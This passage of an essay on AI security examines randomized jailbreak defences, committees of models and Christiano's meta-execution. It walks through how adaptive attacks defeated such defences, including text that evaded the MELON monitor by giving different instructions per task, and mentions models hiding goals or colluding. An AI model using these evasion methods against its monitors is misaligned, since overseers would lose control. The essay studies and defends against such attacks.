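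*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes randomly damaging each copy of the input and then repairing it before the model answers. It reports strong results even against adaptive attacks. Earlier defences with similar claims failed when outsiders attacked them, so this one needs outside tests too.

### Attacking the average

An attacker can look for an input that works on most of the defender's random choices, so he doesn't have to predict them. This means searching for a high p̄(x) instead of a high p(x).

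Athalye and colleagues showed how to do this for image classifiers. An ordinary attack calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer, moves the image in the most damaging direction, and repeats. These directions are called gradients. With a randomized defence, the gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore samples several draws and averages their gradients, because

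∇E_t[f(t(x))] = E_t[∇f(t(x))].

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. The attacker knows what kinds of alteration the defender uses and how likely each is, but not which ones the defender will draw.

Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that resized each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position inside a larger frame. Its designers had tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of these alterations, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate on images it had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging over random samples of the alterations. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs, so a vote among those runs would have failed too.

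Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each step defeated it. Each step then takes about ten times as much computation, which would count as progress under Christiano's definition of security amplification. But a second layer of random changes would not necessarily multiply the computation by ten again, because the attacker can sample both layers together.

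The result is consistent with the guarantee for randomized smoothing, which already allows for an attacker who optimizes the average. Cohen and colleagues proved that small changes can't raise p̄ above one half when the original image has enough support. The random-resizing defence had no such proof, and small changes defeated it.

Suppose a model fails whenever it reads a certain 21-character phrase, such as Christiano's "not playing solitaire". Three copies of the model vote, and each reads a version of the input in which every character had about a 10% chance of being changed. The phrase survives intact in about 11% of versions, so the majority fails about 3% of the time. But if the attacker writes the phrase 20 times, at least one instance survives in about 90% of versions, and the majority fails about 97% of the time.

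Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive version of GCG. SmoothLLM doesn't provide usable gradients, so they optimized strings against a similar system with usable gradients and then tried them on SmoothLLM. These strings worked no better than those from ordinary GCG. This is weak evidence of security, because an attacker can also search without gradients by trying variations of a prompt and keeping the best.

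### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences for language models against attackers who adapt to the defence and have plenty of computation. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model on known attacks, some filter suspicious text, and some rely on a secret that the attacker is not supposed to know.

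They used four kinds of attack, choosing those that seemed most promising for each defence. Some used gradients, some trained a model to write attacks, and others had a model propose variations and kept the best. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. One model retrained to resist planted instructions failed 2% of the time on a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the time against the adaptive search. People in the competition defeated every challenge they faced. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

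None of the twelve defences uses a vote over randomly altered inputs, so the results do not directly refute SmoothLLM. Nasr and colleagues also tested only whether each defence could be broken, whereas security amplification is a claim about how much more effort an attack takes. Still, their work is good reason to distrust any defence that only its designers have attacked.

MELON, which protects agents that use tools such as e-mail, is the closest of the twelve to a group of copies. It runs the model twice on the same outside text, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarize the text. If the model takes the same action both times, the action probably came from instructions in the text, so MELON raises an alarm.

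The automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without using any information about how MELON worked, because it happened to find texts that triggered the harmful action only in the real run. When the attacker fully knew the defense, the success rate was 95%. The attack text told the model to ignore the harmful instructions if it was summarizing a file. Giving two copies different tasks did not protect them, because the attacker could write instructions for each. MELON used a dummy request that the attacker could learn, whereas SmoothLLM draws new alterations for every prompt.

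### The cost of repeated tries

Majority voting makes weak attacks take many more tries if each copy receives a new random alteration of the input every time. Suppose an attacker's input fools a single copy 1% of the time. The attacker needs about 100 tries on average to fool one copy, but about 3,360 to fool a majority of three.

This gives the defender time to notice the attack. If the defender blocks anyone who fails ten times, the attacker's chance of success is about 10% against one copy and 0.3% against three.

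Voting protects less as the attack improves. If the attack has a 30% chance of fooling each copy, the attacker needs an average of 3.3 tries against one copy and 4.6 against a vote of three. Above 50%, voting helps the attacker, as it does when every copy sees the same input.

An attacker facing a large group therefore does better to improve a weak attack than to keep submitting it. If the model is open, he can run the defence on his own computer and refine the attack until it works on most random draws. One or two tries against the real system may then be enough.

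### Why repetition can work in cryptography

Cryptographers also use the term "security amplification" to mean building a strong scheme out of a weak one. *Security Amplification via Robust Indistinguishability Combiners* (Applebaum, Bitansky and Geier, 2026) gives an example with a weak encryption scheme. An attacker who sees an encrypted message can tell which of two possible messages it contains with an advantage of up to 0.1 over guessing. Decryption also fails 10% of the time.

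To strengthen the scheme, the sender splits the message into n pieces so that any group of fewer than half reveals nothing about it. He then encrypts each piece with the same scheme and its own independently chosen key. To learn anything, an attacker has to break many of the encryptions, and breaking one doesn't give him the key to the next. The main term in the bound on the attacker's advantage is at most 0.8^(n/2), which is about one in 70,000 with 100 keys.

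In the encryption example, the keys matter more than the repetition, because the defender chooses them at random, keeps them secret, and uses each for only one piece. Copies of a model that all read the same input have nothing like these keys. Random alterations come closer, because the attacker must choose an input before knowing what each copy will see. But the encryption example assumes that every attacker with limited computing power has only a small advantage against a single key. Nobody has proved the equivalent for a language model with altered inputs.

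Repetition can also fail in cryptography. Suppose several sources produce strings of bits that are random except that the first bit is always 0. A standard way to combine such strings is XOR, which gives a 1 wherever an odd number of the strings have a 1. If just one string is completely random, the result is too. But here every string has the same flaw, so the first bit of the result is always 0, however many strings are combined. This closely resembles a shared vulnerability. Cryptographers have also found it hard to prove that repetition works even when it seems that it should. Applebaum and colleagues report a gap in earlier proofs for an advanced kind of encryption.

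To answer the independence objection, random alterations have to bring p̄(x) well below one half on every input that an attacker can feasibly find. The defender must draw the alterations afresh after the attacker has chosen the input, and they must leave enough of it intact for the copies to perform the task. Randomized smoothing achieves this for many images when the attacker's changes are small. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that attacks are fragile, which a defender would need to establish. Misleading arguments in plain language are the hardest attacks to handle this way, because alterations strong enough to destroy the argument would often destroy the document's legitimate content too.

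## Committees of differently built programs and models

Altering the input leaves every copy with the same weights, and so with the same tendency to accept a well-made bad argument. A more thorough approach is to replace the copies with differently built programs or models. Engineers tried this with N-version programming long before language models existed. Several teams write the same program independently, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. All N versions then run on every input, and the system takes the majority's answer.

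### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of that hope is the experiment Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read up to 100 simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

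Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs failed on the same inputs much more often than these totals suggest. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one California program failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325. Another Virginia program failed only 71 times, but two of the California programs also failed on all 71 of those inputs. A committee of these three that picked one member's complete output would therefore fail at least 71 times, so it would be no more reliable than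 the Virginia program alone.

Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assume versions fail independently may overstate the reliability of N-version programming, and that a system might need more versions than those calculations suggest. They did not conclude that the method is useless. Some of its supporters criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

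Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical systems need. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 100,000. If they fail independently, they fail together on one input in ten billion. Testers would have to run about 30 billion inputs without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

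### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

About half of the faults in the 27 programs involved two or more of them. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases when precision is limited.

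These programmers' programs could fail together without any copying, because the programmers had the same gaps in their knowledge of geometry and numerical computing, and the same parts of the task exposed those gaps. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, this variation in difficulty produces extra joint failures.

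Testing may make the remaining faults more alike. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch mistakes that only one person makes, while common misconceptions are harder to detect. They doubt that the specification caused the shared faults, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities and they had rewritten it.

### Programs written by language models

Writing many versions of a program used to be expensive, but language models have made it cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models, run through five systems that let a model write and run code, and asked each model for one program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the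 same input 429 times, against about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Most of the faulty programs had the same geometry error. Part of the specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this error would report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8.

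Using a different company's system helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every committee of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131. But much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 failed an average of 173 times each. About two thirds of the committees never failed. The rest failed on an average of 416 inputs, almost certainly because at least two members had the circle fault.

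A larger committee would have done better. A vote among all 48 programs would have been right on all one million inputs, because 27 of the programs never failed. A committee of 48 copies of one faulty program would have failed on every input where that program failed. A vote among different programs can therefore correct a mistake that most of them don't make.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs were completely correct, and a vote among five raised this to 91%.

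To judge that improvement, they calculated how much the same programs would have gained from voting if the programs had failed independently. The table shows what share of that gain committees of five achieved.

| Members of the committee | Completely correct | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 94% | 24% |
| At least two models | 91% | 44% |
| One programming language | 92% | 37% |
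| At least two languages | 91% | 44% |
| One style of prompt | 90% | 42% |
| At least two styles of prompt | 91% | 44% |

Mixing models brought committees closer to independence than mixing languages did, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. A developer who gives copies of one model different instructions is therefore unlikely to get much diversity. But even with different models, voting achieved less than half of the possible gain.

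The table also suggests that adding weak models to a committee for variety may make it less accurate. Committees drawn from one model gained less from voting but were right more often, probably because more of them came from the stronger models. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were also more distinctive, so a few strong and different models may be the best combination. However, several of the models they tested were small or old, and newer ones may behave differently.

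On unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, 72% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because each problem had about twice as many unusual tests as ordinary ones, and overlap is easier to detect with more tests. If the difference is real, it favours attackers, who can choose unusual inputs.

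### From shared mistakes to shared attacks

These experiments measured ordinary mistakes. Two systems may make many of the same mistakes but be vulnerable to few of the same attacks, or the reverse. The adversary trained against KataGo won only a few percent of its games against two other Go programs, but the same few empty answers fooled AI judges from several companies.

A second model helps less the more its weaknesses overlap with those of the first. Suppose an attacker tries phrases at random, and one in a thousand makes model A approve a bad plan. The system also requires approval from model B, which is equally easy to fool. If B's weaknesses are unrelated to A's, the attacker needs a million tries on average to find a phrase that fools both. That makes the attack a thousand times harder, which is the kind of multiplication Christiano wanted from security amplification. But if 30% of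 the phrases that fool A also fool B, the attacker needs only about 3,300 tries.

An attacker may not need a single phrase that fools both models, because a long document has room for a separate phrase for each. Finding the two phrases separately takes about 2,000 tries in total, provided that neither interferes with the other. Each further model adds another thousand tries instead of multiplying the total by a thousand. The attack on MELON similarly used text that gave the model different instructions depending on its task.

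This shortcut requires the attacker to test the models separately. If he sees only whether the whole committee approved, he can't tell when he has found half of a working attack. Hiding the individual votes therefore makes a mixed committee more secure, but not by much if he can run the same models on his own computer.

### Variants that cannot fail together

A committee can be more reliable than one whose members fail independently. In *Collaborative Redundant Agents*, Zavala, Huhns and García-Vega imagine three weather forecasters who are each right 70% of the time and who all predict rain. If they use the same program, their agreement adds nothing and the chance of rain is 70%. If their errors are independent, the chance is 92.7%. If all three are never wrong at once, rain is certain.

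A designer would therefore do better to make committee members fail on different inputs, if possible, than to hope that they fail independently. Two members would be enough, because the system can stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs gave different results.

In 2006, Cox, Evans, Knight and colleagues showed in *N-Variant Systems* how to build such a pair for certain attacks on ordinary software. They took one program and automatically produced variants with known differences, instead of asking separate teams to write separate programs. Every variant receives the same input, and a monitor compares their behavior.

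The main example divides memory between the variants. On a computer with 16 memory cells, numbered 0 to 15, variant P₀ would be restricted to cells 0 to 7 and variant P₁ to cells 8 to 15. P₁ would keep in cell 11 whatever P₀ keeps in cell 3. Ordinary users never mention cell numbers, so both variants do the same thing for them.

Now suppose the program has a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite any cell whose number he puts in his input. He wants to change a password stored in cell 3 of P₀ and cell 11 of P₁. If he enters 3, he corrupts P₀, but the operating system stops P₁ for trying to use a cell outside its memory. If he enters 11, the reverse happens, and no other number works on both. When one variant stops, the monitor shuts down the other before it can send anything out.

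Putting both numbers in the same input doesn't help the attacker, because whichever comes first sets off the alarm. In a committee of language models, by contrast, a phrase aimed at one model may have no effect on the other. Learning how the defence works doesn't help the attacker either, because the defence doesn't rely on secrecy. Randomized defences do, since they work only if the attacker doesn't know which random choices the defender will make.

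Cox and colleagues state two conditions for such a system. On normal inputs, the variants must stay in equivalent states, so that they don't raise false alarms or drift apart in ways an attacker could use. For attacks of the chosen kind,

if an input compromises one variant, it must trigger an alarm in another.

The second condition rules out a shared vulnerability only for attacks that rely on the feature in which the variants differ. An instruction to overwrite the cell two places after the current one works on both variants, because it contains no cell number. An attacker might also change only part of an existing address and leave the part that differs between the variants intact.

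Cox and colleagues used a different pair of variants to stop attackers from inserting their own instructions into a program. They attached one tag to every instruction in the first variant and a different tag to every instruction in the second, so a complete instruction that an attacker inserts can have the right tag for at most one variant. The attacker may still be able to shut down the service by triggering alarms, but they counted the defence as a success if it prevented him from stealing or altering data.

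### Applying the idea to misleading arguments

It is hard to see how to build a similar pair of models for misleading arguments. The memory defence works because the attack has to specify a memory cell, which ordinary input never does. A misleading argument uses the same words and many of the same reasoning steps as a sound one, so it has no obvious ingredient that a designer could make invalid in one model without also invalidating sound arguments.

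An operating system automatically detects when a program uses memory illegally, but a committee of models has no equivalent check. When a model accepts a bad argument, its verdict looks like any other, so the only available warning is disagreement between the models.

A developer could try to create that disagreement by giving the models opposite biases. For example, one model might accept official-looking letters too readily, while the other rejects them too readily. The first would accept a forged letter and the second would reject it, so the system would raise an alarm, but it would also raise alarms over many genuine letters. To avoid these false alarms, the models would have to agree about all honest documents and disagree about every misleading one. Such a pair would reliably detect misleading documents, but a developer who already knew how to build a reliable detector would not need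 the committee. With memory addresses, the way computers handle memory provides the detector with little extra work from the designer.

Opposite biases might still help against a narrow kind of deception if a developer can tolerate the false alarms, but they don't guarantee protection against an argument that neither bias affects.

### A million diverse predictors

Christiano once suggested a use of diversity that might need only one good model, whereas a vote needs a majority of its members to be right. As Yudkowsky described it in his 2018 critique, developers would train a million models to predict what a person would do, making them different enough that at least one would predict honestly. Where the predictions differed enough, the system would check with a real person and discard the models that had been wrong.

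If each attempt had an independent one in 100,000 chance of producing an honest predictor, a million attempts would produce about ten, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in 20,000. But if the training method always produced dishonest predictors, a million attempts would produce no honest ones. The attempts would not be independent because they share a training method, just as copies of one model are not independent because they share the same model.

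Yudkowsky first objected that running a million predictors takes about a million times as much computation as running one. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown would make the scheme hopeless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. Fitting all the predictors into one network, as an implicit ensemble, would have needed less computation, but he had given up on that idea, partly because he suspected, without being confident, that even a million predictors would not be enough. Sharing a network might also give the predictors shared weaknesses, which their diversity was supposed to prevent.

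They also disagreed about how many checks the scheme would need. Suppose a dishonest predictor takes a millionth of the probability it should give to ordinary messages and moves it to harmful ones. Each time the system compares its predictions with a real, ordinary message, it looks worse than an honest predictor by only one part in a million. After n checks, the odds that it is honest have been multiplied by

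(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

A million checks reduce the odds by a factor of only 2.7, and a thousandfold reduction takes about seven million. In Yudkowsky's example, each check takes a person a day. He estimated that a large collection of predictors might need 14 million checks or more. Christiano expected a better method to need only a small, fixed number of checks for each bad predictor, but he didn't prove it. He had become more hopeful about verifying how models behave and making their reasoning visible.

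### Do safety techniques fail together?

Developers can also combine different methods for making one AI system safe, an approach known as defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the techniques fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail in the same cases, using all ten is no safer than using one.

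Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions include models that hide their real goals, models that collude, and tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. They relied on argument, without experiments, and call the comparison exploratory.

Dung and Mai found that weaknesses overlapped most among three techniques that are cheap to use today: training a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on the answers of a weaker supervisor. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. The weaknesses of debate and representation engineering, which detects and changes concepts inside a model, overlapped less. According to Dung and Mai's table, only one condition clearly defeats both, which is that a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations. Choosing techniques whose weaknesses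 overlap so little resembles the design of the memory variants, though Dung and Mai can't prove that the weaknesses are separate.

The paper's table lists only two weaknesses of iterated amplification: its high cost and the same risk of dangerous behaviour in new situations. But the text also says that AIs working on different parts of a task might deceive people or collude. It is safer to rely on the text when judging a group of copies, because whatever led one copy to collude would probably be present in the others.

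Dung and Mai also hold that iterated amplification avoids emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in many other areas. They attribute the problem to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and assume that iterated amplification teaches a model its abilities without that stage. A group of copies of an ordinary pretrained language model would not have this protection.

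## Splitting the input so that no copy sees all of it

Diverse committees and random alterations are both meant to stop the members of a group from failing together. Christiano's main answer to the independence objection allows the copies to share every weakness, because the group is still safe from an attack that would work on every copy if no copy ever reads it.

His method, meta-execution, cuts the input into pieces and shows each copy only a few of them. The difficulty is getting useful work out of copies that see so little.

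### Meta-execution on a five-word sentence

The basic unit is a message, a piece of text that may contain pointers. A pointer is a label, such as [red], that stands for another message or for a copy that can answer questions. A copy can use a pointer without seeing what it stands for. Messages that point to other messages form a tree, so a short message can represent a text as long as a book.

Each copy sees only a few messages at a time. It can follow a pointer to see another message, start a new copy, send a message to a copy and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked.

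Suppose a user submits the sentence "Anna is not playing solitaire" and asks whether it affirms something or denies it. The work could go like this:

1. The first copy reads "Does the string with characters [red] affirm something or deny it?" It doesn't see the characters.
2. It asks a second copy to divide [red] into words. The second copy gets help from copies that each look at one character and say whether it is a space. It replies with "the sentence with the list of words [blue]".
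3. For each word, the system starts a copy that sees that word and nothing else of the sentence. The copy that sees "solitaire" can tell others that its word is the name of a game.
4. Other copies question these five and build up the meaning in layers. The top layer is "the assertion that [green] has the property [purple]". The pointer [purple] leads to "does not have the property [white]", and [white] leads to "is currently doing [black]".
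5. The first copy reads the top layer, follows [purple], and replies that the sentence denies something.

The first copy has answered correctly without learning anything about Anna or card games, and no copy has seen two words of the sentence side by side.

Nothing in the tree changes, so when a copy answers a question, the system keeps the earlier version and adds a new one that remembers the exchange. A message that corrupts the new version leaves the old one unharmed. Each job also has a budget of perhaps a billion operations, and a copy that asks for help must give the helper part of its own budget. Even the final answer can stay in pieces, because the system can extract it with small questions, such as what the first letter is or whether a number is odd.

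Some copies look at small pieces of the input, and the rest read only what other copies have written. What these copies read depends partly on the attacker and partly on the other copies, which try not to write anything that one of them couldn't handle. Christiano hoped that an attacker would need extra work to overcome those efforts.

### The phrase about solitaire

Christiano tried meta-execution on his imaginary agent that fails whenever it reads "not playing solitaire". Three copies voting on the sentence about Anna would all fail. Meta-execution sends the three words to different copies, so none of them sees the whole phrase.

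He then made the problem harder by supposing that the agent fails if it even thinks of the phrase. A copy that reads one letter at a time and gets as far as "not playing so" might guess the rest. The defence also has to work against weaknesses that nobody has discovered, because the attacker may be cleverer than the defender, so it can't rely on finding the phrase first and avoiding it.

The copies still have to write to each other about what Anna is doing, and one of them might write the fatal phrase by accident. Christiano proposed randomizing the wording. If a copy chooses among ten ways of expressing each of the three words, it writes the exact phrase about once in 1,000 messages.

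A failure rate of one in a thousand is still too high for a long computation. If the idea comes up in 1,000 messages, there is a 63% chance that the phrase appears at least once. But these failures are random, so a vote can reduce them. If three copies carry out each step, each with its own random wording, two of them fail at the same step about three times in a million. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of this happening at least once is about 0.3%. The vote works here because splitting and random wording have made failure rare.

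The example suits the method because the phrase is long and unusual. If the agent failed on the words "one more", Christiano would give up, since an agent like that isn't secure enough to start with. Splitting also can't protect a copy from a single word that defeats it.

Processing every message word by word would be very slow, but the scheme spreads the work over several rounds. One round trains a model on groups that process sentences word by word. In the next round, copies of that model can process whole sentences, so a copy given a thousand-word message only has to divide it into sentences.

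### Arguments that persuade when they shouldn't

Splitting the words among copies doesn't help against a clever bad argument, like the one that might persuade ten copies of Christiano at once, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano imagined an agent that judges human arguments well enough that hearing one usually makes its beliefs more accurate. A far more intelligent arguer might still be able to convince this agent of almost anything.

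Meta-execution would have to split up the judging too. A copy would receive the question "Does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and decide what to ask about each part, instead of reading the argument and noticing how convincing it feels. Christiano believed that people could find such procedures that were more accurate than relying directly on intuition, though he thought this had to be tested by experiment.

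He also needed a test for unreasonable persuasion. If you learn that you will hear an argument, will judge it correctly, and will come to believe some claim, you may as well believe the claim now. An argument persuades unreasonably if a full account of how it changed your mind wouldn't convince you that you should have been persuaded. For example, a salesman who makes a sale by wearing his customer down until midnight persuades unreasonably, because an account of the evening wouldn't give anyone a reason to buy.

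Suppose the group accepts a bad argument, and a copy that reviews the record of the group's reasoning agrees with the decision. If a single step was wrong, another round of amplification can split that step more finely. But the reviewer may instead have misjudged the record as a whole. An attacker could look for an argument that persuades the group, whose record persuades the reviewers, whose review persuades the next reviewers, and so on without end. Such an argument would be a fixed point, something that a process leaves unchanged. If one exists, further rounds of amplification can't make an attack harder than finding it.

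Christiano accepted that this would be an obstacle to security amplification, but he had great trouble imagining a plausible example. He also wasn't sure whether an argument that passes every review should be called unreasonable.

Splitting the input doesn't protect against a shared mistake that fits inside a single step. For example, training might leave every copy of a model with the same false belief about the safe dose of a drug. An argument that relies on this belief will pass every review, because the copies reviewing it share the belief. This is consistent with Christiano's earlier statement that security amplification can't remove weaknesses that come from training.

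### Judging claims about film reviews one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether human judges can evaluate an argument when each sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Without seeing the rest of the argument, at least four judges rated how likely each step was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

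The analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones. People who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. When the arguments had two levels, the system accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, so it judged about 69% of the claims correctly.

However, Ought chose the passing mark and the way to combine the judges' ratings after seeing the results. With another choice, only 60% of the claims the system accepted were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

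Ought also examined nine false claims that the system had accepted. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. Ambiguous quotations also caused problems. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the quotations described them as "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere, the review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but these details were too scattered for the second expert to fit into a short quotation. Claims like this could look more than 60% likely to someone who saw only the quotation and less than 10% likely to someone who had read the review.

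The experiment is modest evidence that people can judge some arguments in pieces. It is weaker evidence about security, because Ought didn't compare these judges with people who saw the whole argument, and no attacker searched at length for arguments that exploit the splitting. The film example suggests that an attacker might succeed by picking an accurate quotation whose meaning depends on a distant part of the text.

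### Intuitions that nobody can take apart

Splitting has to stop somewhere, because a person may be able to answer a question in twenty seconds without knowing how she did it. Most of these intuitions may be sound, but a few could be badly wrong. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally. An attacker would arrange a case so that the overall result depended on that answer.

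Since the intuition can't be split, Christiano proposed changing how the system uses it. The copies can ask about many versions of the case with the details varied at random, and compare the answers. They can look for reasons intuition might be unreliable in this kind of case. They can also treat the intuition as one piece of evidence among others, so that a strong intuition about a thought experiment doesn't decide the answer by itself.

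As with random noise and image classifiers, varying the details helps only if the mistake depends on them.

Christiano thought it unclear why anyone should call a reaction a vulnerability if it survives all these checks. That view is reasonable for some moral questions, where there may be no better standard than a person's considered judgment, but it is less convincing for factual ones. If a model misreads a certain kind of log entry however it is worded, an intruder can exploit this weakness even if no copy can find a reason to doubt the reading.

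### How unexpected a question has to be

All three examples depend on small pieces being safer than large ones. Christiano later tried to turn this into a general argument, for which he needed a measure of how complex a question is. He imagined a person choosing questions at random by any method that isn't malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability that the person comes up with question Q, its complexity is

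k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

If the logarithm is base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up about once in a thousand draws has 10 bits of complexity, and one that comes up about once in a million has 20. A short question can be very complex on this measure if almost nobody would think of asking it.

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single copy, and k⁰ the level at which questions become too simple to split. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, a group of copies can keep splitting a question until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one copy, and a group made of groups should be harder still to attack. This would hold even if the attacker knew an attack that worked on every copy, because no copy would read all of it.

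Christiano listed five things that the argument needs:

- a procedure for splitting questions, for which he proposed meta-execution
- a suitable definition of complexity
- an argument that every question above the level k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones
- an argument that every question below that level is safe
- an argument that the group is corrigible as long as its members are

For the third item, he built the splitting process into the definition of µ. Half the time, the imaginary person draws a random question and then picks at random one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. If a question Qᵢ leads to the subquestion Q′, the chance of reaching Q′ by this route is µ(Qᵢ) × 1/N × 1/2. Adding up all such parent questions, and allowing for other ways to think of Q′, gives

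µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

A subquestion is therefore simpler than its parents if enough different parents lead to it. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could help answer whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether the Spanish flu caused [a], and a copy that sees only the subquestion can't tell which.

Suppose N = 16 and each parent has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or a complexity of 40 bits. If 64 parents lead to the same subquestion, their probabilities add up to 2⁻³⁴. Dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁹, so the subquestion has a complexity of less than 39 bits and is simpler than any of its parents. If only eight parents lead to it, the bound is 42 bits, which doesn't guarantee that the subquestion is simpler than its parents.

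The bound equals the parents' complexity when there are 32 parents. This means someone who sees the subquestion should have at most a one in 32 chance of guessing which parent it came from, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

An attacker can try to prevent this by submitting a question so unusual that its subquestions come up nowhere else. If a subquestion has only one parent, of 40 bits, the bound rises to 45. The copy that splits the question then has to find subquestions general enough to arise in many other contexts, and the formula doesn't guarantee that any exist.

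Each level of splitting may also reduce the input only slightly. If each level removes one bit, going from 40 bits to 27 takes 13 levels, and with 16 subquestions for every question, the bottom level has about 4.5 quadrillion pieces. Nobody could run that many copies. Distillation would avoid this, but training could add new weaknesses.

### Are simple questions safe?

Christiano felt safe about 100 million random questions, which correspond to about 27 bits, and unsafe about 10³⁰, which correspond to about 100 bits. He didn't know where in that range attacks would start to appear.

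Christiano thought the lower figure was easy to test. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds can produce about two million in a year of full-time work. He guessed that if they try to write questions that look like attacks, they will find real attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. At 50 times the rate, a year's work would equal testing 100 million random questions.

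But he was thinking of a thoughtful person who has heard about all the known risks, and current language models may be much easier to fool. The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested often accepted punctuation alone or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer. A sample of 100 million random marking tasks would very probably include such answers. For a judge like that, kᴬ could be well below 27 bits, which would make 27-bit pieces too large.

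Christiano wrote of his own measure of complexity that "there's no way that this is the right definition". He expected a better one to require that even a small set of subquestions comes from a wide range of different questions. His definition also measures only how likely a well-meaning person is to ask a question. An ordinary question can still be dangerous, so somebody has to show that the simple questions are safe.

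### Abilities that work only on the whole

Dai doubted that people can split up everything they know how to do. A translator who has learned from thousands of examples can't explain most of what she knows, and can use it only by reading a whole sentence. If no copy is allowed to read a whole sentence, the group can't use that knowledge.

Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to keep splitting anyway. Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the agent might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer, able to answer only the billion most common questions. The billionth most common question has a complexity of at least 30 bits, so even this overseer would handle some questions slightly above the level he considered safe.

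The scheme then depends on whether enough copies of such an overseer can recover any ability they need, using grammar books, databases and other outside sources. Christiano called this an open question. He thought that if amplification worked well, it was about equally likely to use a set of basic reasoning steps that people understood or a messier set learned from people.

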